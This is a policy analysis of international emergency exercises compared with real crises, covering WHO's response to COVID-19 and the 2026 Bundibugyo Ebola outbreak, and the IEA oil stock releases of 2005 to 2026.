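### From the first signal to the declaration

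This timeline draws on WHO's log of its own actions (WHO, 2020) and, for the events in Wuhan, on the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about unusual pneumonia, and the notices leak online |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases. WHO's China office sees the statement, and WHO's media monitoring picks up a separate report |
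| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks the Chinese authorities for information |
| 2 January | WHO's representative in China repeats the request |
| 3 January | Chinese officials reply |
| 5 January | WHO informs all member states through its protected website |
| 11 January | WHO says it has received the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee meets twice and cannot agree |
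| 30 January | The committee agrees, and the Director-General declares an international emergency |

WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources before China's focal point reported it. If the national government heard about the cases when Wuhan sent out its notices on 30 December, it had until 2 January to assess them and notify WHO. In that case, China was about a day late, even if its reply of 3 January counts as a notification.

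A communication exercise could have revealed the risk of a slow reply. New Year's Day is a public holiday in China, and an unannounced test request on a holiday would have shown whether anyone was ready to answer.

Better messaging would have done little to reduce the next delays. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and the National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing findings about it without permission. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that state laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. An official could pass every round of Crystal and still follow an order to keep a result secret.

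It is harder to say how much China knew about transmission between people. On 14 January WHO said that limited transmission was possible, but the same day it relayed a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of it. A Chinese government expert publicly confirmed transmission between people on 20 January. According to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*, China later protested that it was being judged unfairly for days when its authorities were still trying to understand something unknown. China also pointed out that it had locked down Wuhan when other countries had reported only seven cases. This is a reasonable defence of early scientific mistakes, but it does not explain the delay in releasing the sequence.

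WHO also waited to declare an international emergency. On 22 January its emergency committee said it had too little information to decide, and the next day the 15 members were evenly split. Several disliked having to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing. The Director-General could have declared an emergency anyway, but he followed the committee and reconvened it a week later. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

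An earlier declaration might not have changed much, because many governments did little after the actual one. On 4 February, when only 176 cases were known outside China, the Director-General urged countries to use the "window of opportunity". Almost three weeks later, the leaders of an international mission to China warned that much of the world was not yet ready "in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used.

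Prompt reporting depends on a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others, as *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains. Crystal and JADE tested part of that capacity. Testing willingness would require senior officials who have something to lose by reporting, and even they might report more readily in an exercise than in a crisis. The committee's decision would have been easier to rehearse. WHO could have given a mock committee a week of incomplete data and observed how long its members waited for more before deciding.

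### Whether preparedness scores predicted results

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries. Both countries then had many deaths from COVID-19, and researchers began to ask whether such scores had any predictive value.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the index and the scores from WHO's outside evaluations with how quickly countries detected their first case and how many people per million died in the first months. Neither score predicted either result well. The risk of importing cases from China was a much better guide to when a country detected its first case, and the share of people over 65 was a better guide to deaths.

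Another study, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, covered 96 countries that had received outside evaluations between 2016 and 2019. Its regressions also showed that the scores were of limited use in predicting COVID-19 deaths, although higher scores went with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) noted that earlier research had found the same pattern for communicable diseases. One plausible explanation is that deaths from familiar diseases depend on the clinics and laboratories that evaluators inspect, while results in a new pandemic depend more on government decisions.

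The timing of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, so differences in the score accounted for about 30% of the variation in death rates. Vaccines had arrived by then, and a country that was good at buying and delivering them could make up for a bad start.

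All these studies compare whole countries, so they cannot isolate the effect of preparedness. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, receive more travellers and record more of their deaths, all of which make their early results look worse. The studies are good evidence that a high score did not guarantee a good response, but they give little reason to think the capacities behind the scores were useless.

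### The British inquiry and Exercise Pegasus

The United Kingdom's second place is hard to reconcile with the first report of its Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024. The inquiry found that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had assumed it could do little to stop the disease from spreading. It also found that governments had not learned enough from exercises such as Cygnus and Alice.

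The inquiry recommended that the four governments of the United Kingdom hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that they publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months setting out who will do what. By comparison, the report on Cygnus became public four years after the exercise.

The government held the next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus. Its main sessions followed an invented disease through emergence, containment and mitigation, so ministers and officials could practise trying to stop an outbreak, which the players in Cygnus could not.

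### The 7-1-7 target

While Britain was reviewing its exercises, other countries began to measure their performance in real outbreaks. WHO and Resolve to Save Lives, a non-governmental health organisation, developed the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the authorities, and seven days to complete the early response.

A review team reconstructs four dates. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness during Cross-Border Bundibugyo*, describe the intervals between them:

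- Detection runs from the day the disease emerges to the day any source first records the event.
- Notification runs from then until someone formally tells the public health authority responsible for acting.
- Response runs from notification until the last of seven early actions is complete. These are investigating the outbreak, assessing the risk, confirming the disease in a laboratory, treating patients and controlling infection, starting public health countermeasures, informing the public, and setting up coordination.

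Unlike the deadlines in the health regulations, the 7-1-7 target covers the days before a clinic recognises a disease. By this measure China was late at the first step, detection, in 2019, because the earliest known patients in Wuhan fell ill in the first half of December. But the notification that the target requires can be entirely domestic, so a country could meet the whole target without telling any other country about an outbreak.

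The first multi-country study looked back at 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Countries met the detection target in 54% of these events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. They met all three in only 11 events (27%). These figures may overstate performance, because the study could not include outbreaks that nobody noticed.

The date of emergence is the least certain of the four, because investigators often find earlier cases afterwards. A country can therefore seem to have detected an outbreak quickly only because it has not traced it far back. Still, dozens of countries and institutions have adopted the target. In 2025 WHO assessed whether 17 African countries could apply it to their past outbreaks, according to its *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025).

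### Polaris I and II

WHO's new global exercises test the supply of trained people. They are based on the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework WHO launched in 2023 for organising national emergency staff and lending them across borders.

The first exercise, Polaris I, took place on 3 and 4 April 2025, according to a presentation by the Global Health Emergency Corps (2025). More than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and networks responded to a fictional virus. *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025), a WHO announcement reproduced in the Saudi Medical Journal, lists Canada, Colombia, Costa Rica and Denmark among the participants, but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

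Polaris II, held on 22 and 23 April 2026, was larger, with 26 countries and territories, 600 experts and more than 25 partner organisations responding to an outbreak of an invented bacterium, according to WHO's *Practicing today for tomorrow’s emergencies* (2026). National teams activated their emergency centres, worked out which staff they lacked, called on reserves and asked for help from abroad. Organisers surveyed what partner organisations could offer and matched it with countries' requests during the exercise.

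The largest powers appear to have been missing again. *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026), from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), lists Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Paraguay and Suriname as participants. The United States, which had left WHO, did not take part. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) names Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines from the Western Pacific, but neither China nor Japan. An exercise without the largest powers can test cooperation among willing countries, but it cannot show whether a large country would share information that might damage its economy or reputation.

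The scenario would have made that hard to test in any case. By the time players joined, the outbreak had reached 27 countries and WHO had already declared an international emergency. Polaris II therefore skipped the stage when the worst delays of January 2020 occurred.

In the week after the exercise, WHO and PAHO published mostly praise from participants, but some officials named faults. An official from Paraguay said the region needed to warn the public earlier and standardise how communities report disease, which would take political will and steady funding. Colombia's emergency coordinator wanted information systems that could exchange data, and saw a case for reserve centres that could buy and distribute supplies quickly. None of these accounts included response times or the number of staff requests that went unmet. WHO promised an after-action report, which PAHO said would include recommendations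 for each country and region.

WHO also took part in narrower exercises in 2025. One simulated vaccine manufacturing in a pandemic, and another, for the G20 group of large economies, simulated financing a response. Financing was a sensible subject, since both Cygnus and Crimson Contagion had shown that the money was not ready. WHO's health staff also joined the nuclear exercise in Romania that June.

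### The amended regulations

The amendments to the health regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. In *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), WHO presented them as a result of lessons from the pandemic. The text, which is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024), leaves the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO unchanged.

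Two of the changes replace "may" with "should" in provisions on sharing information. A country that lacks the facts to decide whether an event is notifiable "should" now keep WHO informed, and WHO "should" share what it knows with other states if a country refuses its offer to help assess a serious event. The new wording makes it harder to justify withholding information, but it still does not require anyone to share it.

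The amendments also created a level of warning above an international emergency, called a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption. This only partly answers the committee members who objected to a yes-or-no choice in January 2020, because they wanted a level below an international emergency.

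Each country must also name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. The focal point may not have the power to make other ministries act, so future rounds of Crystal and JADE could benefit from including the authority.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

On 24 April 2026, the day after Polaris II ended, a health worker in Bunia, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, developed a fever. This was the first known suspected case in an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine or treatment. The outbreak became the first major test of the amended regulations.

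On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in nearby Mongbwalu that had killed four health workers in four days (WHO 2026). A rapid response team investigated on 13 May, and a laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, identified the virus on 15 May. WHO put the delay in detection at four weeks, and Cullinan's *WHO Declares DRC Ebola Outbreak a Public Health Emergency* (2026) reports the same figure from the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. WHO's dates for the first symptoms and the confirmation are only three weeks apart, but the outbreak probably began well before the first known case.

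The Congolese response missed the 7-1-7 target. The alert came 11 days after the health worker fell ill, and laboratory confirmation, one of the seven actions due within a week, took another 10 days. WHO waited for that result before announcing the outbreak, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). By then there were 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when officials announced the West African epidemic in 2014.

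Lack of capacity explains much of the delay. There was fighting in the province, and early symptoms resembled malaria or typhoid. Twenty samples tested negative at the provincial laboratory because its standard test was designed for a different type of Ebola. Anderson's *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (2026) reports that the laboratory that could identify Bundibugyo, the rarer type, was 1,700 kilometres away. An exercise could have exposed the testing problem beforehand if organisers had sent the provincial laboratory a safe sample containing Bundibugyo genetic material. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed it, because participants would have assumed that the test worked.

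Uganda did much better, meeting all three targets. Its first patient crossed the border on 8 May, a community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May, and the country completed the last of the seven actions on 16 May. Detection took six days, notification less than one and the response two. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them from transmission inside the country, and it detected no new ones after 16 July.

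The detection result depends on which events mark the start and end of the period. A private hospital in Kampala admitted the patient and took a sample on 11 May, but the review dated detection to the community leader's call three days later. The reviewers, many of them from Uganda's health ministry, reconstructed the dates at a workshop eight weeks into the outbreak and acknowledged that participants might have wanted to please their superiors. Uganda had also dealt with similar outbreaks for nearly 20 years and had received informal warning of suspected cases across the border. Exercises may have contributed, but the review credits that experience, a trained workforce and strong leadership.

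WHO itself acted faster than in 2020. On 17 May, two days after the laboratory result, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) announced an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. For the first time, the Director-General declared an emergency before convening the committee, which met two days later and agreed with him. When he decided, WHO was still following up with both countries' focal points about their official notifications.

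The amendments explain little of this speed. Under the 2005 text, the Director-General could already consult the affected state first and, if it agreed, ask the committee only which measures to recommend. In May 2026 both governments cooperated, and WHO thanked them for their frankness. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the amended rules would work if a government disputed the facts.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. The Director-General replied that WHO supports countries' work and does not replace it. He declined to blame cuts in US funding for surveillance, though other critics did.

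The epidemic kept spreading despite a quick declaration, and by August it was already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, according to the CDC (2026), the US public health agency. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Health workers were following up 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%, and were short of transport, money and safe access to the affected areas. Polaris II had rehearsed requests for extra staff, but not moving people through a war zone.

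## Oil stock exercises and real releases, 2002 to 2026

Since the IEA began its Emergency Response Exercises (EREs) in 2002, members have taken collective action five times: in 2005, in 2011, twice in 2022 and in March 2026. The latest release was still under way eight months after members agreed to it.

### How the exercises work

An ERE consists of the email exercise in members' capitals and the two-day meeting in Paris. In Paris, delegates learn how the world oil market works and practise using the Initial Contingency Response Plan, the procedure for carrying out a joint release. They discuss the filmed disruption partly in small groups led by the more experienced delegates.

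The IEA writes in its entry for the OECD compendium that the exercise is difficult to run mainly because regional oil markets differ and because some delegates are new to their jobs while others have worked on oil emergencies for years. The Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a committee of national delegates, agrees on the objectives beforehand and reviews the results afterwards, so members help to design and evaluate the exercise they take part in.

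The EREs are much lighter than the ASTs and closer to training than to testing, since the organisers guide delegates through the plan. As the IEA describes it, neither part requires a government to order a release, hold a sale or move any oil.

### Exercises with countries outside the IEA

IEA members accounted for only 46% of world oil demand in 2018. A large importer outside the agency could offset part of a release by buying oil for its own reserves at the same time. During a disruption, the IEA therefore asks partner countries whether they can put more oil on the market, or at least avoid stockpiling while members release stocks. It has set up emergency hotlines with several of them.

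The IEA has also held exercises with these countries on their own territory, in Thailand in 2009, India in 2012 and China in 2015. *IEA holds first Emergency Response Exercise in China* (McAleavey, 2015) describes the two-day Chinese exercise, held in the port city of Ningbo. More than 70 people from 13 countries attended, including Chinese officials and oil companies. After a training session, they worked out responses to two invented disruptions. The IEA stressed transparency at the event, which matters because outsiders can't judge whether a country is hoarding oil without knowing how much it is storing.

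China took part again in February 2018, when 44 countries joined an exercise that tested communication under time pressure and the reporting of emergency data. According to the IEA (2018), the participants represented about 70% of world oil demand. They also included India, Indonesia, Morocco, Thailand and eight European Union countries outside the agency.

These exercises introduced officials to one another and to the IEA's procedures, but they did not commit any government to cooperate. In March 2026, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) noted reports that China, India and Korea were restricting exports of refined fuels. China and India had practised with the agency in 2018, and Korea is a member. China also had large crude stocks after buying heavily over the previous year.

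### The missing exercises

The IEA announced two exercises in 2018, the one in February and another in Paris on 28 and 29 June, which it called its ninth ERE (IEA, 2018). The two were probably parts of the same exercise, because the February event tested the same things as the email part and the June event lasted the usual two days.

The IEA postponed the tenth ERE, due in 2020, because of the pandemic and did not hold it until 19 November 2024, when more than 100 delegates met in Paris. The non-members it named included Argentina, India, Kenya and Moldova, but not China. The series started in 2002 and reached its ninth exercise in 2018, consistent with one every two years, but on that schedule the 2024 exercise would have been the twelfth. The IEA had therefore missed two rounds and gone more than six years without a main exercise, although it continued to describe the EREs as biennial.

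### The releases of 2005, 2011 and 2022

Both of the 2022 decisions fell within that gap. The table compares them with the other collective actions since 2002.

| Shock | Decision | Time from shock to decision | Volume agreed (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days | 60 |
| Libyan civil war, from February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 4 months | 60 |
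| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 days | 62.7 |
| The same invasion | 1 April 2022 | 36 days | 120 |
| War with Iran, 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days | 400 |

The kind of shock explains much of the difference. Katrina knocked out platforms, pipelines and refineries in a member country within a day, so nobody had to argue about whether the loss was real. Libya's exports dwindled over several weeks, and members waited to see whether other producers would replace them. They acted two weeks after OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, met and failed to agree to raise output.

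The 2011 release was also the most disputed of the three episodes. OPEC's secretary general publicly asked the IEA to stop it. The IEA maintains that its system is for supply shortages and "not a tool for price intervention", but most consumers experience a shortage as a higher price, so the distinction is hard to apply. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) describes the 2022 US release from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a response to price disruptions, and treats softening price shocks as part of the reserve's modern purpose.

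The amount of oil that reaches the market can be smaller or larger than the amount members agree to release. In 2005 the United States offered 30 million barrels of crude from its reserve but sold only 11 million, because companies did not want the rest. In 2011 it sold 30.6 million. In 2022 it released 180 million over six months. IEA members together had agreed to make 182.7 million barrels available, including 136 million from government stocks, so at least 44 million of the American barrels were in addition to the joint plan.

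The first decision of 2022 came 44 months after the ninth ERE, and members still needed only five days to agree. This suggests that a recent main exercise is not essential for a quick agreement. Earlier exercises may still have helped, since some of the officials who handled the 2022 decisions had probably attended them, and the IEA also runs training and coordination activities between exercises. The release was also modest, at less than a sixth of what members would release in 2026.

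### The decision of March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In 2025 about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, had passed through the Strait of Hormuz. By 11 March the war had cut the flow to less than 10% of its prewar level.

Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, called an extraordinary meeting of member governments for 10 March. The next day, the IEA (2026) announced that all 32 members had agreed to make 400 million barrels available. The agreement came within the agency's standard of a couple of days.

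They look slower when measured from the start of the war. The decision took eleven days, more than twice as long as in early 2022, although this was the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. In that time, attacks hit refineries in Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Crude prices rose by $20 a barrel in the first week and then swung by almost $35 in a single day, the largest daily swing ever. Part of the delay may have been reasonable, since nobody knew at first how long the strait would stay closed, and a release this large would use up about a third of the members' government stocks if companies contributed nothing.

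National plans followed quickly. By 15 March, according to the IEA (2026), members had committed about 412 million barrels. Four days later, the total had reached 426 million. The IEA (2026) published a list of contributions by country, and these were the largest:

| Country | Pledge (million barrels) | Where the oil would come from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Government stocks, all crude |
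| Japan | 79.8 | Government crude and companies' refined products |
| Canada | 23.6 | Higher production |
| Korea | 22.5 | Not yet known |
| Germany | 19.5 | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | Not yet known |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Company stocks, mostly refined products |

The list covered only 30 of the 32 members, and for seven of those it gave just a total, not the kind of oil or who held it. Canada and Mexico, which have no duty to hold stocks because they are net exporters, had promised to pump more oil instead. Without their 28 million barrels, the plan came to just under 400 million.

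### How quickly the oil came out

The March decision set no end date, and each country would release its oil over a period that suited its "national circumstances". Members in Asia and Oceania planned to start at once, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March. This order made sense because refineries in the Asian and Oceanian members imported 4.6 million barrels of Middle Eastern crude a day in 2025, compared with 1.3 million in Europe and less than half a million in the Americas.

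The United States began releasing oil on time. Its reserve must be able to start within 13 days of an order, and the first barrels left in late March. By mid-May, members had released about 164 million barrels, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*.

The release then slowed sharply. The Oil & Gas Journal reported the IEA's figures for May to July, and the last row is calculated from the totals the agency gave for the end of July and early October.

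| Period in 2026 | Average release (million barrels a day) | Oil counted |
|---|---|---|
| May | 2.5 | Government stocks |
| June | 1.5 | Government stocks |
| July | 0.75 | Government stocks |
| August to early October | About 0.4 | All contributions |

From 11 March to 7 October, members released 325 million barrels, or about 1.5 million a day. Much of the oil came early in that period. Members in Asia and Oceania released 44 million barrels in May, 8 million in June and 4 million in July.

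Members slowed their releases mainly because they needed the oil less. In June an interim ceasefire between the United States and Iran let tankers leave the Gulf again, and Japan and Korea found it easier to buy crude. But shipping came under threat again in July, and the world's observed oil inventories fell by 69 million barrels that month. Members were then releasing less oil while the market was tightening.

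By late summer, most of the oil still being released was probably American. The US reserve fell from 298.7 million barrels at one point in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve hits lowest level since January 1983*, to about 284 million in early October. That drop of roughly 15 million barrels is more than half of what all members released between the end of July and early October.

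Even at its fastest, the release could replace only part of the missing oil. World supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. According to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026), the 400 million barrels equaled about 26 days of the crude that normally passed through Hormuz.

### The wrong kind of oil

Emergency stocks are either crude, which a refinery still has to process, or finished products such as diesel and jet fuel. About 70% of the oil pledged in March was crude. The proportion varied greatly by region, because European governments hold mostly products while the American reserve contains only crude.

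In the first weeks, Asian refineries lacked crude. As the war went on, attacks damaged refineries in the Gulf, and the war in Ukraine damaged others. The shortage shifted to diesel, and more crude could do little to help if refineries could not process it. By the end of July, members had more than 100 million barrels left to release, and the IEA noted that most of it was crude.

Governments also had less control over stocks they didn't own. A government can sell or lend its own oil. For stocks that companies must hold by law, which made up 119 million barrels of the March pledges, it temporarily lowers the amount required. The companies may then sell the oil, but they don't have to sell it that week or sell it abroad, so this kind of release can be complete on paper before any extra oil reaches customers.

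### The condition of the American reserve

The United States had pledged 40% of the total, so the whole release depended heavily on the condition of its reserve. The oil lies in 60 salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana, and operators bring it up by pumping water in underneath it. The reserve is supposed to be able to deliver 4.4 million barrels a day for 90 days, but it has never had to do so. The 2022 release, the largest until then, ran at about 1 million barrels a day.

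The reserve probably could not reach its full rate. In 2023 a technical committee found that seven of the reserve's eight delivery streams would fall short, because the caverns held too little oil or because the oil had warmed and would give off dangerous gases. Most caverns at one site have a single well, so if that well fails, operators can't reach the oil underneath. Officials told GAO that they were holding the equipment together with "Band-Aids". The Department of Energy estimated that clearing its backlog of major maintenance would cost $230 million, and it had spent an average of about $11 million a year on such work since 2014.

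These faults probably did not determine how fast oil was released in spring 2026. According to figures in the Miami Herald, the reserve shrank by 9.1 million barrels in the week to 22 May, or 1.3 million a day. That was faster than in 2022 but only 30% of the design rate. The amount left became a greater concern later in the year. Occhino (2026) reported in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that the reserve was at its lowest level since 1982 and would fall to about 243 million barrels once the United States had delivered everything it had promised. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had warned that emptying the caverns too far could damage them.

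GAO called the 2022 release an "unplanned stress test". The Department of Energy had formally evaluated much smaller test sales, but by May 2026 it had not evaluated the 2022 release. Officials said they had been too busy. The department therefore began a larger joint release without a written account of the problems in the previous one, such as leaking pumps and pipes that staff had to repair while the release was under way.

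### The speed-up in October

By autumn, diesel had reached record prices in many countries, and President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other governments put more of the fuel on the market. On 2 October the leaders of the G7 group of large economies agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel coming in the first 20 days. They also promised not to restrict energy exports to one another.

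At a meeting on 7 October, IEA members agreed to complete their already announced releases "as soon as possible" and to prioritize diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). They still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public emergency stocks, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel.

Governments and analysts disagreed about how much of this oil was new. Hürriyet Daily News noted that the G7 had not said whether its 100 million barrels included the 75 million not yet released from the 400 million announced in March. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that some governments doubted that the IEA's figure was a new intervention. The arithmetic supports those doubts, since adding 100 million barrels to the 325 million already released gives 425 million, almost exactly the total of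 the national pledges in March. However, some members had released more than they promised, so part of the oil may have been additional.

Birol then wrote to all members, including those that had completed their share, and urged them to consider releasing more diesel. On 15 October the Governing Board confirmed that members had released about 330 million barrels and had about 100 million still to release. According to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), members planned to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. The Board wanted the rest released promptly but "in line with national circumstances", the same condition as in March.

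The market had begun to recover by November. In its monthly report, the IEA said supply had exceeded demand for the first time since the war began and inventories had grown by 52 million barrels in October. But refineries had not recovered, and Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) shows that the agency was still relying on diesel from emergency stocks to cover the shortfall in the coming months.

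### Whether practice made the difference

The 2026 response can be read as evidence that organisations do well at what they rehearse. The EREs had covered contact, data reporting and the joint decision, which took days, but not physical delivery, which took months.

The first half of this reading is broadly right about the period from 10 March. Members met, agreed and submitted plans within five days. Practice may have helped, but the decision took longer after the shock than it did in 2022, even though the tenth ERE had taken place only 16 months earlier. In 2022, the last main exercise was almost four years old. The two real releases of 2022 may have prepared members better than any exercise, because each government had to find out who could authorise a sale and who would buy the oil.

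The second half is much weaker, because a low daily rate does not by itself show that delivery failed. Members always meant to deliver the oil over months. The United States took six months over its 2022 release because the president had ordered about a million barrels a day. A government also has good reason to hold some oil back when it cannot predict how long a war will last, and the Asian members slowed their releases when crude became easier to buy.

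The United States has also rehearsed delivery, through test sales that began in 1985. A test sale of 5 million barrels in 2014 revealed problems with the commercial pipelines and storage that the reserve depends on. Congress then ordered sales every year from 2017 to 2023, mostly to raise money, which gave staff regular practice but added to the wear on the equipment. This practice does not seem to have been decisive, because the United States was not well ahead of the other members by October 2026. The fall in its reserve suggests that it had released about 131 million of the 172 million barrels it pledged, or 76%. The other members had together released about the same share of their pledges.

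Members were slow to make the second decision. The IEA had warned over the summer that the remaining stocks were mostly crude while refined products were running short, but members did not agree to put diesel first until 7 October, after Trump's threat and the G7 meeting. The EREs are supposed to prepare people for this kind of choosing and agreeing, but they concentrate on the *initial* response plan, and two days in Paris leave little time for the simulated crisis to change after the first release.

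The email part of the exercise could cover some of this with little effort. The IEA could ask each government how much diesel it could deliver within 20 days, which company or agency holds it, and who would have to sign the order.

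## Why exercise programmes become easier or lapse

The organisers of the oil, nuclear and health exercises have sometimes made them easier, postponed them for years or stopped holding them. They often had sensible reasons, such as saving money or keeping reluctant participants involved. Most of the pressures behind these decisions would affect an exercise on any subject.

### How the pressure builds up

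Governments that take part in an international exercise usually also approve its design. Each government knows where its own system is weak and can keep that part out of the test without saying why. The United States argued for a narrower oil test in 1985, and was unusual only in doing so openly.

Organisers also simplify exercises for innocent reasons. For *Lessons We Don’t Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) reviewed official reports on major incidents such as Hurricane Katrina and questioned 11 experienced incident managers from American cities. They found that organisers simplify procedures to fit the available time and money, so participants often fail to appreciate how hard the real work is.

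Embarrassment adds to the pressure to make exercises easier or let them lapse. A government that announces a failed exercise takes the blame at once, while the benefit of correcting the fault may come years later, when somebody else is in office. According to Donahue and Tuohy, officials too often announce successes and do not mention problems. The public then assumes everything is under control, and agencies do not get the money they need to fix the problems.

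Keeping evaluations confidential removes outside pressure to correct faults, and officials may still hold back for fear of their own superiors. In the American agencies, people were so afraid of blame that they often removed the details that made a lesson useful to others.

Senior officials can spare little time for exercises. If they send deputies instead, the deputies practise passing on information, but nobody practises making the decision. In real disasters too, incident managers said, the people agencies send to joint emergency centres usually have no authority to make decisions.

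Corrections then need a budget and someone responsible for them. By the time a report on a disaster comes out, the leaders have often moved on and the money has gone elsewhere. Writing the report can make matters worse, because an agency's staff may feel that they have already learned from the disaster. Similarly, Britain's pandemic board did not meet for a year while work from Cygnus remained unfinished.

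Donahue and Tuohy found the same five problem areas in one disaster after another: command, communications, planning, resources and public relations. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they read the reports without a formal coding method and a heading such as "communications" is broad enough to fit almost any disaster. Its recurrence does not prove that agencies repeated the same mistake.

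They also describe a lesson that agencies applied quickly. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, police tactical teams across the United States changed their procedures within 18 months. Every community had a school and worried parents, the local police admitted that they had handled the attack badly, and a police network sent the new procedure to every department. By contrast, fire services took five years to set up the rescue teams that many in the field already knew they needed, and many firefighters died in that time.

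Finally, a real crisis can force organisers to cancel the next exercise, because they also run the response. This is reasonable, since a real emergency is better practice than an invented one. But cancelling does harm when nobody makes up the missed round, as when the IEA went more than six years without a main exercise.

### Plans that mainly reassure

Some preparations may be weak because their main purpose is to reassure people. The sociologist Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* that some plans for extreme disasters are "fantasy documents", which have no chance of working but still serve organisations and the public as symbols of control, order and stability.

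*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, from the University of Chicago Press, draws on Clarke's research on the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. The town of Valdez, where the Alaskan pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have a spill plan, with very precise figures. Of every 4,000 barrels spilled, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse, and 1,600 would reach the shore. Crews would recover all but 100 of those barrels.

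Clarke says nobody had ever recovered even 20% of a spill on open water. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them to a huge spill. Government agencies approved the plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment.

Brown and Eriksson (2008) note in *A plan for (certain) failure* that plans reassure organisations, policymakers and the public, despite doubts about whether they guide anyone in an emergency. Thomas Birkland applies Clarke's term to the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters. In his summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, he warns that investigators may prefer simple explanations or deflect blame from powerful people, for example by attributing the Katrina disaster to the "poor decisions" of impoverished residents who lived below sea level. He thinks real learning is possible if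 governments design investigations to avoid these distortions.

Clarke's argument is hard to test, because a bad plan looks much the same whether its writers wanted to reassure people or lacked experience. He allows that officials may believe in their own plans. He writes more about plans than exercises, but an exercise can make a fantasy document more convincing if organisers choose conditions in which the plan works. Japan's mild nuclear drills before 2011 probably had this effect.

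### The case for easy exercises

An exercise that exposes few faults can still be worth holding. New officials learn the procedure, offices correct their phone numbers, and people meet the colleagues they will have to trust in an emergency. A regime that has been idle for years may stay usable mainly because of these benefits.

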